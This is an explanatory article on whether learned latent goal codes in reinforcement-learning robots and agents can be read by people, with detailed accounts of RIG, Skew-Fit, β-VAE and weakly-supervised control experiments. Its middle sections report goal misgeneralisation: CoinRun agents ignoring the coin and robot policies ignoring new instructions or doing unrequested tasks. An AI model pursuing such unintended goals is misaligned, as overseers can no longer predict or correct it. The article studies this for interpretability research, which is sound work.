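# Whether learned latent goal representations make reinforcement-learning agents' goals inspectable by humans

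## What a latent goal is and what it would mean to inspect one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Designers choose the function that produces the rewards, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward it collects over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns each state into an action. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, and people can infer almost nothing from its individual weights about what the agent will bring about.

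Some of these agents receive or hold a goal in a more compact form called a latent goal, which is a vector (an ordered list) of learned numbers rather than words or coordinates. Suppose one number corresponded to the position of a cup and another to the angle of a door. A person could then read the agent's goal from the list and set a new one by changing the numbers. This is difficult in practice, partly because few learned representations are organized so clearly, and partly because the agent may not act on the numbers that the person reads.

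### Policies that take a goal as an input

An ordinary policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. It performs the one task its reward function describes. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes a goal g as an extra input, and designers train it to reach whichever goal they give it. For example, a robot arm might move a puck around a table. The state s is the current camera image, the action a is a small movement of the gripper, and the goal g is a photograph of the same table with the puck in the far left corner. If the photograph instead shows the puck at the near edge, the same network should drag the puck there.

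Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, give the usual training objective. The training program draws a goal from a set of goals, runs the policy, and adds up the rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Training increases the average of R over the sampled goals. Each reward now depends on both the state and g, so the designers need a way to score how close the current scene is to the goal.

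### From a goal image to a latent goal

Pixel-by-pixel comparison, the obvious score for photographs, works badly. Nair and colleagues point out that two similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images. A shadow across the table changes thousands of pixels, far more than a small puck does when it moves from one corner to another.

Their remedy is an encoder, a network that turns an observation such as an image into a latent vector. The same encoder e maps the current image s to z = e(s) and the goal image g to z_g = e(g), and the reward is the negative distance between the two vectors, r = −‖z − z_g‖. The policy receives the latent goal z_g instead of the goal image. Short vectors are also easier to learn from than raw images, and the training program can create practice goals by drawing vectors at random, without anyone having to photograph them.

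None of these advantages requires that a person can understand z_g. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, put the designers' case in a more exact form: a goal code should keep enough information for an optimal policy, and it should discard whatever has no bearing on reaching the goal, such as background noise. Their ideal code describes a goal by how long it takes to get there from everywhere else. In a world with K states it is the list

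[d\*(s₁, g), d\*(s₂, g), …, d\*(s_K, g)],

where d\* is, in a world without chance events, the length of the shortest path. A network learns a shorter vector that stands in for this list. The method improved goal-reaching across 20 simulated tasks, but no entry in the shorter vector need correspond to the puck's horizontal position or to anything else that people have a word for.

A better goal code does not always improve performance. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built exact travel-time codes for mazes and then damaged them by degrees, which hardly changed the agents' success rate. The same interventions on the code for the agent's current state more than doubled the success rate. These agents received state readings rather than camera images, and the case for an encoder is strongest with images,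 so much of that case still stands. But the result does mean that a success rate can be a very poor indicator of how well organised a goal code is, so anyone who wants to know has to examine the code.

Codes are more likely to be readable when they line up with factors of variation, which are nameable features of the environment that can change independently, such as an object's horizontal position. In a disentangled representation, each dimension of the latent vector responds to only one factor. Researchers disagree on the details. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) contrasts definitions that require a change in one dimension to correspond to a change in one factor with definitions that require a change in one factor to move only one dimension.

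If dimensions 1 and 2 both follow the puck's horizontal position and nothing else, a person can interpret either number but has to change both to command a new position. If dimension 1 instead mixes horizontal and vertical position, each coordinate affects only one dimension, but a value of 0.4 could mean many different places on the table. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020), which trained a robot arm on goals arranged by labelled object positions, uses a definition that excludes both cases.

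### Commanded goals and pursued goals

The commanded goal is the goal that someone gives a goal-conditioned policy. The pursued goal is the outcome that the trained agent's behaviour tends towards, whatever the command or reward was. Designers hope the two goals match.

A network can encode a goal that has almost no effect on what the agent does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took robot policies that receive written instructions and changed the instruction to name a different object, one that was visible and within reach, without changing the scene. Across four policies in simulation, the arm still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Results were much the same for the two policies that were also run on physical robots. The new instruction did reach the network, since in the two policies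 tested this way, a simple classifier could recover the newly named object from the activations almost without error. These policies take their commands in words and learn mainly from demonstrations rather than reward, but the gap between encoding a goal and acting on it would be the same for a latent goal.

A likely reason is the training data. When a scene always appears with the same task, the scene alone is enough to determine the task, so training puts little pressure on the policy to use the instruction. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a simulated kitchen in which ten tasks share one layout, so the scene does not reveal the task. For two versions of one policy in this kitchen, the instruction did determine which task the robot carried out. But when given an empty instruction, all six policies tested started moving in every episode,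 and five of them completed some task that nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. A person who looked only at the instruction might have expected the arm to stay still.

An agent with no goal input can still pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently and ran to the end of the level, but it mostly ignored the coin. Goal misgeneralisation is this competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations that differ from training. It differs from a loss of competence, in which the agent gets stuck or flails.

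The training score could not show which goal the agent had learned, because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level. The main reason for wanting to inspect goals is that good training scores are compatible with several goals, and the differences appear only when the situation changes.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent whose goal was neither the intended one nor a simple alternative, so any short label for it would be slightly inaccurate. The agent earned points for apples, lost points to monsters, and could pick up shields, which earned nothing but gave protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples, though less single-mindedly than a pure shield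 collector would.

Changing the training levels can also reduce the problem without inspection. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found, in simple grid worlds, that agents resist the failure better when training concentrates on levels where they fall furthest short of the best achievable score. But to vary the coin's position by hand, someone must already suspect that the position matters. Even after the failure appears, behaviour may not show which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to show that their agent had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall at the end of the level.

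Looking inside the network might settle such questions sooner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a maze agent that sometimes ignores its cheese. But such a search may find no representation of a goal, because Shah and colleagues' definition attributes a goal to an agent based on its behaviour and does not require the network to represent that goal.

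### Four claims and the measurements that support them

Even where a code exists, its numbers mean nothing in isolation. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the point about rewards: a reward of 7 has no meaning until something ties it to preferences over behaviour, and two quite different sets of numbers can express the same preferences. A latent goal is in the same position. A value of 0.7 in its third dimension acquires a meaning through its relation to the world and to what the agent does, and a person has to be able to grasp that meaning for it to be of any use. To say that a goal is inspectable is therefore to make up to four claims:

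1. The code tracks a named feature.
2. Behaviour follows the code.
3. A person can read the code.
4. Reading the code helps the person predict, direct or correct the agent.

Correlation is enough to support the claim that the code tracks a feature. If a latent vector has only a few dimensions, researchers can plot each one against a feature such as the puck's measured position. For a large network, they use a probe, a small model trained to predict a named feature from the network's internal activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. Researchers test a probe by measuring how well it predicts the feature on examples it was not fitted to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that an ordinary probe identifies only what information can be decoded from the activations. The network may not use that information,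 as the robots that went for the wrong object show.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to interpretability. The lowest rung concerns whether A goes together with B, the second whether changing A changes B, and the top whether B would have turned out differently in a particular case had A been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above. A probe provides evidence on the lowest rung, but the claim that behaviour follows the code belongs on the second, so testing it requires changing the code and observing the agent's behaviour.

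For a commanded goal, this means changing the command while keeping everything else fixed. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with policies whose goal input is a learned direction. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated robot reached its goal in 45.8% of trials with the correct direction and in 0.2% with the direction reversed. In a puck-pushing task, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still often touched the puck. These policies clearly depend on their goal input, but a drop in success does not by itself show that the agent now heads where the altered input points. To show that, the experimenter has to record where the agent ends up.

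A policy can also depend on its goal more or less strongly. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) measured how much a policy's output changes when the goal changes slightly, as a share of its response to all its inputs. It found that training on more distant goals lowers that share.

When the goal sits inside the network and there is no command to change, researchers use an activation edit, which means they alter internal activations while the network runs and see how behaviour changes. A common edit replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. A consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the edited representation has causal influence. Barez and colleagues caution that an edit may disturb several features at once, or may produce the expected behaviour in a way largely unrelated to the supposed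 mechanism, and that a direction found in one setting may fail in another.

Probes and edits don't involve the person who is supposed to read the code. Testing whether people can read it requires showing them the code, or a display derived from it, asking what goal the agent is pursuing, and scoring their answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), a study of explanation methods for reinforcement learning, trains a separate agent on each of several reward functions and asks users to identify the agent's goal from an explanation. This design provides a definite right answer, but that answer is the goal used in training, which differs from the goal the agent pursues when goals misgeneralise. Under this scoring, a user who correctly saw that the CoinRun agent was heading for the end of the level would be marked wrong.

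Two tasks can test whether reading a latent goal helps people predict or control an agent's later behaviour. In a prediction task, people see a new situation and forecast what the agent will do. In a correction task, they change the goal to get a particular result, and the experimenter runs the agent to see whether they got it. Both tasks need a comparison group that has watched the agent but not seen the latent code, since people can learn a lot from watching. In one trial that Jiang and colleagues illustrate, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the robot picked up the tomato sauce both times. A person with an accurate probe of the instructed target would have read "BBQ sauce" and predicted the wrong bottle. Someone who had only watched the robot in that scene before would probably have predicted the right one.

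## Robots that invent goals from unlabelled images

Nair and colleagues gave their robots the encoder half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of network that *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced. A VAE learns to compress and restore images without labels.

### From an image to a latent vector and back

Training a VAE on an image takes four steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a small cloud of possible latent vectors.
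2. The training program draws one vector z at random from the cloud.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns z back into an image.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

reconstruction error + β × ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoded image is from the original. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the cloud is from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to this term but carries no information about the image. Training therefore uses a dimension only where doing so reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases β times the divergence. The original VAE has β = 1. A β-VAE usually has a higher value, which researchers hoped would push independent features into separate dimensions.

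The same term lets the robot invent goals. It packs the clouds together around zero, so a vector drawn from the bell curve usually decodes to a plausible scene.

### Practising on imagined goals

In 2018 Nair and colleagues used this property in a method called reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG). The robot first moves at random and takes pictures, 10,000 of them for most of the simulated tasks. A β-VAE learns from the pictures, and the program fits a bell curve to the resulting latent vectors. The program then draws a latent goal from that curve, lets the robot try to reach it, and rewards the robot for getting close to the goal in latent space.

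The program also reuses old experience by pairing a recorded movement with a different goal and recomputing the reward, which requires only two latent vectors. Half of the substitute goals come from the bell curve and half from images the robot saw later in the same attempt.

After training, a person sets the robot's goal with a photograph. When a real robot arm pushed a puck, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials. An earlier method that worked directly on pixels left it 14.9 cm away.

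RIG could choose practice goals that the robot had no way to reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) pointed out that RIG's sampling method assumes the robot can reach every scene in its collection at any time. If the collection includes pictures of several different pucks, for instance, a sampled goal may show a puck that is not on the table.

A robot that moves at random seldom opens a door, so nearly all its pictures and sampled goals show a closed door. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) gives rare scenes more influence by weighting each picture by q(s)^α, where q(s) is the estimated probability of the scene s and α lies between −1 and 0. If 90% of the pictures show the door closed and the rest show it open, open doors make up 25% of the reweighted collection with α = −0.5 and half with α = −1. The VAE learns from the reweighted pictures,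 the robot practises on the new goals, and the cycle repeats. In training on a real door, a robot using RIG alone began to open it only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, the robot opened it occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half.

Both methods predate the large robot policies that take written instructions. Their scores show where the object ended up, not whether any single latent dimension stands for its position. (*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* later measured how closely the dimensions of a Skew-Fit agent follow object positions.)

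### Separating a ball from a distractor

The organisation of the code matters more when the scene contains something the robot cannot control. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) simulated an arm with seven joints and two balls of different sizes. The arm could grasp and move one ball but could not affect the other, a distractor that moved at random. The agent saw the scene only as a 64 × 64 pixel image.

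The researchers trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150, each with ten latent dimensions, on images showing both balls in random positions. To see what each dimension encoded, they varied it while holding the other nine fixed and looked at the decoded images. In the β-VAE, two dimensions encoded the x and y positions of the graspable ball, two encoded those of the distractor, and the other six were unused. In the ordinary VAE, no dimension corresponded to just one coordinate.

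They then grouped the dimensions into five pairs, or modules. For each attempt, the agent picked a module, drew target values for its two dimensions, and ignored the other eight. The agent learned without a reward, by storing its attempts. To reach a new target, it looked up the attempt whose outcome had come closest in those two dimensions and repeated that attempt's motor commands with some random variation.

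The agent also kept a running score of its progress in each module, based on how much closer the latest outcome came to its target than the outcome of the earlier attempt with the most similar target. The score, which the researchers call interest, determined the chance of picking module i:

p(i) = 0.9 × interestᵢ / (total interest) + 0.1 / (number of modules).

With five modules, even one in which the agent made no progress kept a 2% chance.

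The researchers ran each version of the agent 20 times, with 10,000 attempts per run, and measured exploration by dividing the area into 900 cells and counting how many the ball reached. With the β-VAE and modules, the agent explored as well as one that received the true coordinates of both balls. With the ordinary VAE, modules made exploration worse than treating all ten dimensions as one goal, because each module held only part of the ball's position and was also affected by the distractor. When the distractor stood still, modules no longer improved exploration, but the β-VAE representation still did.

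In the β-VAE agent, interest was high only for the module that held the graspable ball. Without any labels, the agent had found which dimensions it could control, but not what they stood for. According to a footnote in the paper, the experimenter matched latent variables to objects. A person inspecting such an agent can use the interest scores to narrow down which dimensions to examine, but someone still has to look at decoded images to name them.

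The β-VAE separated the balls cleanly partly because they differed in size. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues explain that the larger ball contributes more to the reconstruction error, so the model encodes it first and the smaller ball later. The separation appeared in most training runs, but not all. The exploration experiments used one fixed representation of each kind, so the 20 runs do not show how exploration varies when the encoder is retrained.

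### Why unlabelled images cannot pick out the human axes

That variation can be large. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, using six VAE-family methods and seven image collections with known factors. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, since measures such as reconstruction error did not consistently correlate with the scores.

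They also proved that no method can solve the problem for arbitrary data without built-in assumptions. Any set of two or more independent latent variables has infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every old one. Each alternative set has a decoder that generates the same images with the same probabilities.

A puck on a table shows how this can happen. Suppose its horizontal position x and vertical position y are independent standard Gaussians and together determine the photograph. One network has the readable latent vector (x, y) and a decoder D(x, y). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives

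a = (x − y)/√2 and b = (x + y)/√2.

Both a and b have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for rotated Gaussians this means that they are independent. So (a, b) has exactly the same distribution as (x, y). A second decoder can absorb the rotation by undoing it before it draws the picture:

D′(a, b) = D((a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2).

The two networks produce the same photograph for every position of the puck, so no number of unlabelled photographs can distinguish them. The VAE's penalty may not distinguish them either, because the rotation changes neither the sum of the squared means nor the sum over the σs when the encoder is equally uncertain about both coordinates. RIG's reward is also the same for both networks, because rotating the current vector and the goal vector together does not change the distance between them.

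The difference is large for a person reading the code. The correlation between a and x is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a accounts for only half the variance in x. The value a = 0 fits every point on the diagonal where x = y, including the centre of the table and two of its corners. Someone who raises a by 1 to push the puck to the right will move it 0.71 to the right and 0.71 down.

Gaussians make the example easy, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. With other distributions, one can stretch each coordinate until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the stretching.

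Locatello and colleagues doubted that disentanglement was the reason RIG and the two-ball agent had worked well. Their doubt is hard to answer for RIG, because rotating its latent code leaves its rewards unchanged. The two-ball experiment gives better evidence that disentanglement helped, because it compared two codes directly and the agent did better with the one that represented the balls separately. But its main version used pairs of dimensions, and two target values fix the ball's position whether or not the axes within the pair are rotated. The agent needed the ball separated from the distractor to explore well, but a person reading single numbers also needs x separated from y.

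### Replacing numbers with a vocabulary of codes

Some researchers replaced continuous latent vectors with a limited set of learned vectors, called codes. In this method, vector quantisation, the network replaces the encoder's output with the nearest code from a list called the codebook. Because a code can be reused like a word, several groups suggested that codes might have meanings people could recognise.

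Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*, applied this to goals in a method called DGRL. DGRL splits the latent goal into segments and replaces each with its nearest code. They tried from 1 to 16 segments, and 16 worked best. The agent's reward can be the share of segments in which the current scene and the goal have the same code.

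The paper's motivating example is a robot that picks up fruit. If one segment held the colour and another the kind of fruit, a robot that had practised on red apples and green pears might also manage a red pear. The codes were meant to help with unfamiliar goals like this, and the paper proves that using them can raise a lower bound on the expected reward for such goals. However, training the codebook does not tie any segment to colour or kind. If 12 of 16 codes match, the reward is 0.75, but a person who does not know what the other four stand for cannot tell what is still wrong.

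Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, tested whether codes correspond to objects. They studied IRIS, an agent with a world model (a network that predicts future latent states so the agent can plan without acting). IRIS describes each scene with codes from a list of 512. These codes represent what the agent observes, not its goal, but they come from the same technique.

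The researchers ran IRIS in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. For each code in each scene, they used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the code. They then cut out the hottest regions and used an image-recognition network to measure how much each code's cutouts resembled each other, because if a code stood for water, its cutouts should all show water.

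The researchers dropped the blank heatmaps, about 90% of the total, which left 205,231 heatmaps for 477 codes. For most codes, the pieces cut from the game's images were hardly more alike than random pieces. They were more alike for a handful of codes, including one that consistently picked out the numbers in the agent's inventory. The researchers also found codes for grass and water.

The image-recognition network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it may have missed some regularities in game graphics. But the researchers got much the same impression when they looked at sample cuttings themselves. They suggest that training never required one code per object, since the codes only had to reconstruct the whole image together.

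### What structure, time and interaction can restore

The impossibility result applies to learning with no assumptions about the model or the data. Locatello and colleagues suggested using interaction, weak labels or the order of events in time. Later researchers have looked for identifiability, a guarantee that every network that fully meets the training objective recovers the true factors up to some known ambiguity. How much a person can read from the learned representation depends on that ambiguity.

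In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) gave what they describe as the first such guarantee for features learned in reinforcement learning. Their agent practises many skills, each a direction in latent space, and earns reward for moving its latent vector in the current skill's direction. The encoder learns to make the skill recognisable from the change between consecutive observations. If the skills are varied enough and some further assumptions hold, the latent vector equals *As*, where *s* is the true state and *A* is a fixed but unknown matrix.

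The 45-degree rotation is one such matrix, so this guarantee does not rule it out. In simulation, the researchers knew the true states and could fit a linear map from the latent vectors to them. The map worked well even for an agent that saw only camera images. Without known states to fit the map, a person would still see mixtures.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that a world model can recover the state up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) if every true latent direction is easier to predict than any nonlinear alternative. If the actions are also varied enough, the model can recover how the state responds to each one. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives a guarantee of recovery up to a linear map for LeJEPA, a training method that does not reconstruct images. In tests on a simulated reaching arm, the data supported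 identifiability when the samples covered the states evenly in all directions, but not when they came from a goal-directed policy, which visited only a narrow range of states. It may therefore be hard to learn a readable code from a competent agent's ordinary behaviour.

*DSReg* (2026) goes further and recovers the individual latent variables up to a signed permutation. Each learned number corresponds to a single variable, though the order is arbitrary and any number may have its sign flipped. A person would only have to work out which variable each number represents and in which direction it increases.

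Restrictions on the decoder can also help. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires that small changes in different latent variables alter the image in perpendicular directions, and presents its proof as a direct challenge to the impossibility result. The two results are compatible because this requirement is a built-in assumption. In the simplest case, the proof also needs the same condition as linear independent component analysis, an older technique for separating non-Gaussian signals, so the Gaussian puck would remain ambiguous.

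In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026) built a VAE that receives an observation and an action and predicts the outcome. Training favours using as few latent dimensions as possible for each action. They prove that, under certain conditions, this separates factors according to which actions depend on them. In an artificial test with four factors and two actions, the factor that both actions shared was almost completely disentangled, but some of the others stayed mixed.

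They also simulated objects that differed in mass and electric charge. The two actions were a collision, whose outcome depends on the mass, and switching on an electric field. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field that the network could not control, both outcomes depended on both quantities, and each latent dimension mixed mass and charge. Without the magnetic field, the two dimensions separated. One encoded the mass, and the other encoded the charge divided by the mass, rather than the charge itself as the researchers had expected, because that ratio alone determines the object's path in an electric field. A person who took this number for the charge would wrongly conclude that two objects with the same charge but different masses had different charges.

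## A robot arm whose goal dimensions follow labelled object positions

Unlabelled images do not determine which axes a latent goal should use, but people can supply that information by comparing pictures. In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues used such comparisons to train simulated robot arms, a method they call weakly-supervised control (WSC). They then checked whether each number in the latent goal matched where the arm left an object.

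### Labels that compare two pictures

A labeller looks at two images and answers a yes-or-no question about each factor of variation. Is the door open wider in the second image? Is the lighting brighter? Is the robot closer to the door? For factor k, the label is

y_k = 1 if f_k(s₁) < f_k(s₂), and 0 otherwise,

where f_k(s) is the factor's value in image s. The labeller never has to estimate an angle or a coordinate. In the simulated tasks, the researchers generated every image from known factor values, so the answers could be free of mistakes. For a separate set of photographs of a real robot, a person did the labelling.

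The simulated training sets were small, with 256 or 512 images of 48 × 48 pixels. Training on the labelled pairs takes four steps:

1. A generator network turns a random latent vector, drawn from a standard bell curve, into an image.
2. The program generates two images this way and labels the pair according to which latent vector has the larger kth number.
3. A discriminator network learns to tell these pairs from the real labelled pairs, while the generator learns to fool it. The generator can only succeed if its images look real and if a larger kth number goes with, say, a wider door.
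4. An encoder learns to recover the latent vector from the generated image.

The researchers then discard the generator and the discriminator and keep the encoder.

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) devised this training method and worked out what the labels guarantee. They split disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. For example, the latent number for an object's horizontal position is consistent if the number and the position determine each other, whatever else changes in the scene. It is restrictive if changing the number alone alters nothing in the generated image except the horizontal position. The paper proves that when training succeeds completely, ranking labels for one factor guarantee consistency for that factor but not restrictiveness, and labels for every factor guarantee both.

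Consistency is the more important of the two for reading a goal. If the number for horizontal position depends on nothing else, a person can read it on its own, even if the encoder has mixed the lighting and the gripper's position together in its other dimensions.

The earlier work used image collections containing every combination of factors in equal amounts. The robot scenes did not meet this condition, because two solid objects cannot occupy the same place and a lifted object is always next to the gripper. So the guarantee is a reason to expect readable codes, but the researchers still had to measure how readable the codes were.

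### Practising in the chosen dimensions

Before the robot starts practising, the designers choose which factors matter for the task. A scene with a gripper and three objects has eight position coordinates. When the task is to push the blue object, WSC uses that object's two coordinates, so the latent goal z_g is a list of two numbers.

For each attempt, the program either encodes an image from the robot's past experience or draws a new goal. In the second case it draws each number evenly from the range between the smallest and largest values that the encoder gave for the training images. The reward after each step is

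r = −‖e_I(s′) − z_g‖²,

where s′ is the new image and e_I keeps only the chosen dimensions of its code. If the goal is (0.5, −1.0) and the object's current code is (0.1, −0.7), the reward is −(0.4² + 0.3²) = −0.25. If the encoder has separated the factors well, moving the red object or the gripper leaves this reward unchanged. In Skew-Fit, the reward uses every dimension of the VAE's code, so the arm can also lose reward because the gripper or a distractor is in a different place from the one in the goal image.

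WSC learned faster than RIG and Skew-Fit on pushing, lifting and door-opening tasks, and its lead grew as the scenes became more varied. Computing Skew-Fit's reward in the labelled dimensions, without changing how it chose goals, helped slightly in the harder scenes but fell short of WSC. Much of WSC's advantage therefore came from practising on goals that differed only in the labelled dimensions.

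Another variant of Skew-Fit learned to predict the exact factor values from its code. It did worse than WSC, even though exact values are stronger supervision than comparisons. A probe might well find the object's position in such a code, but the agent still practises on goals drawn from the whole code, which mixes relevant and irrelevant features.

In WSC, only the goal has labelled dimensions. The policy receives the current scene through a separate VAE, whose best setting had 256 unlabelled dimensions. A person could therefore read where the object is supposed to go, but not what information about the current scene reaches the policy.

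### Sweeping the goal and recording where the object ends up

Lee and colleagues tested whether the arm's behaviour followed the two goal numbers by running the trained policy on a grid of their values and recording the blue object's final position each time. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each goal number and the matching coordinate. This correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

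They did the same for Skew-Fit, after choosing the two latent dimensions that correlated best with the object's true position. That choice requires knowing the true positions. In WSC, the labels determine in advance which dimension represents which coordinate.

The table gives the average correlation and 95% confidence interval over five training runs.

| Objects on the table | Coordinate of the blue object | Skew-Fit | WSC |
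|---|---|---|---|
| One | x | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| One | y | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Two | x | 0.59 ± 0.50 | 0.69 ± 0.37 |
| Two | y | 0.44 ± 0.68 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| Three | x | 0.44 ± 1.05 | 0.78 ± 0.11 |
| Three | y | 0.38 ± 1.44 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |

WSC has the higher average in every row, but the two methods clearly differ only on the y coordinate with one object. In the other five rows, WSC's average lies inside Skew-Fit's interval. Some of these intervals extend beyond 1, the highest possible correlation. The interval in the last row is also wider than the usual formula allows, since five correlations averaging 0.38 can give an interval of at most about ±1.28. The safest conclusion is that Skew-Fit's three-object results varied too much to give a precise estimate.

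The evidence about WSC by itself is firmer. Most of its correlations were high and repeatable, with four of the six intervals no wider than ±0.05. The exception is the x coordinate with two objects, where ±0.37 implies that at least one run was much worse than the others. Anyone who relied on such a code would have to check the agent they had trained, because a good average over five runs does not guarantee that the next run will produce a readable code.

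The three-object comparison may also be less fair to Skew-Fit than it looks. The researchers used the VAE size that gave Skew-Fit the best performance, which was four latent dimensions for the pushing tasks. That is too few for each of the eight coordinates to have its own dimension. A larger latent space learned without labels might have been easier to read, although the agent would have performed worse.

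The researchers also tested the encoders without the policy, by encoding test images and correlating each latent number with the true position in the image. With one object, the correlations were 0.97 for x and 0.95 for y with WSC's encoder, and 0.78 and 0.65 with the VAE. With three objects the difference was much larger, at 0.96 and 0.92 for WSC and 0.12 and 0.15 for the VAE. The three-object intervals here are at most ±0.18, which is narrow enough to show a real difference.

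The encoder results show that the code tracks the object's position, and the sweep shows how closely behaviour follows the code. With one object, the WSC figures are nearly the same in both tests. With three objects, the correlation for x falls from 0.96 in the encoder to 0.78 in the sweep. The goal number still represented the right coordinate, but the arm placed the object there less reliably, perhaps because the other objects got in the way.

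The sweep also doesn't show whether the arm learned to treat the numbers as a target position for the object or as a direction and distance to push it. In the trajectories that the paper plots, the blue object always starts in the centre of the frame, so both rules give the same result. Running the sweep again from other starting positions would distinguish them. The reward depends on position, but the policy may have learned a different rule, as in CoinRun.

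### What a correlation means for someone reading the goal

Suppose a person reads one goal number and uses the best-fitting straight line to predict where the object will end up. The typical size of the error is

σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the final positions and r is the correlation. At r = 0.95 the error is 0.31σ, and at r = 0.78 it is 0.63σ. A correlation of 0.78 may sound close to 0.95, but it doubles the error.

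In Pong and colleagues' version of the pushing task, the puck could be anywhere in a 30 × 20 cm area. If its final positions were spread evenly along the 30 cm side, someone who always guessed the middle would typically be wrong by about 8.7 cm, the standard deviation. Reading a goal number that had a correlation of 0.95 with the puck's position would cut the error to 2.7 cm, which might be good enough to predict which of two cups the arm will knock over. With a correlation of 0.78, the error would be 5.4 cm, and the reader could often tell only which side of the table the object is heading for.

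These errors assume that the person already has the straight line relating latent numbers to object positions. A correlation stays the same if every latent number doubles or shifts by 10, so it can't be used to work out how many centimetres a change of 0.1 represents. The ranking labels determine which direction counts as "more", but not the units. To calibrate the latent numbers, someone has to run the arm with several goals, measure where the object ends up, and fit the scale and offset.

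The true relation between a latent number and an object's position may also be curved. The researchers sampled each object coordinate evenly over its range, apart from corrections to avoid collisions, while the generator's latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution. If training matches the two distributions exactly, raising the number from 0 to 1 moves the object across 34% of its range, and raising it from 1 to 2 moves it only another 14%. The correlation for such a code is √(3/π), or about 0.98, even though the number determines the position perfectly. The best encoder correlations in the paper are 0.97 and 0.98, so some of the apparent error at that level may come from curvature. A person could correct for this by using a calibration curve instead of a straight line.

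A correlation of 0.78 leaves 39% of the variance unexplained, which is too much for curvature to account for. Some of it could come from the other goal number. The paper reports the correlation of the first number with x and of the second with y, but not of the first with y or the second with x. Its plots do show the object moving roughly along one axis as one number changes, but a person who wanted to move the object only sideways would also want the missing correlations.

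### How many labels, and how accurate

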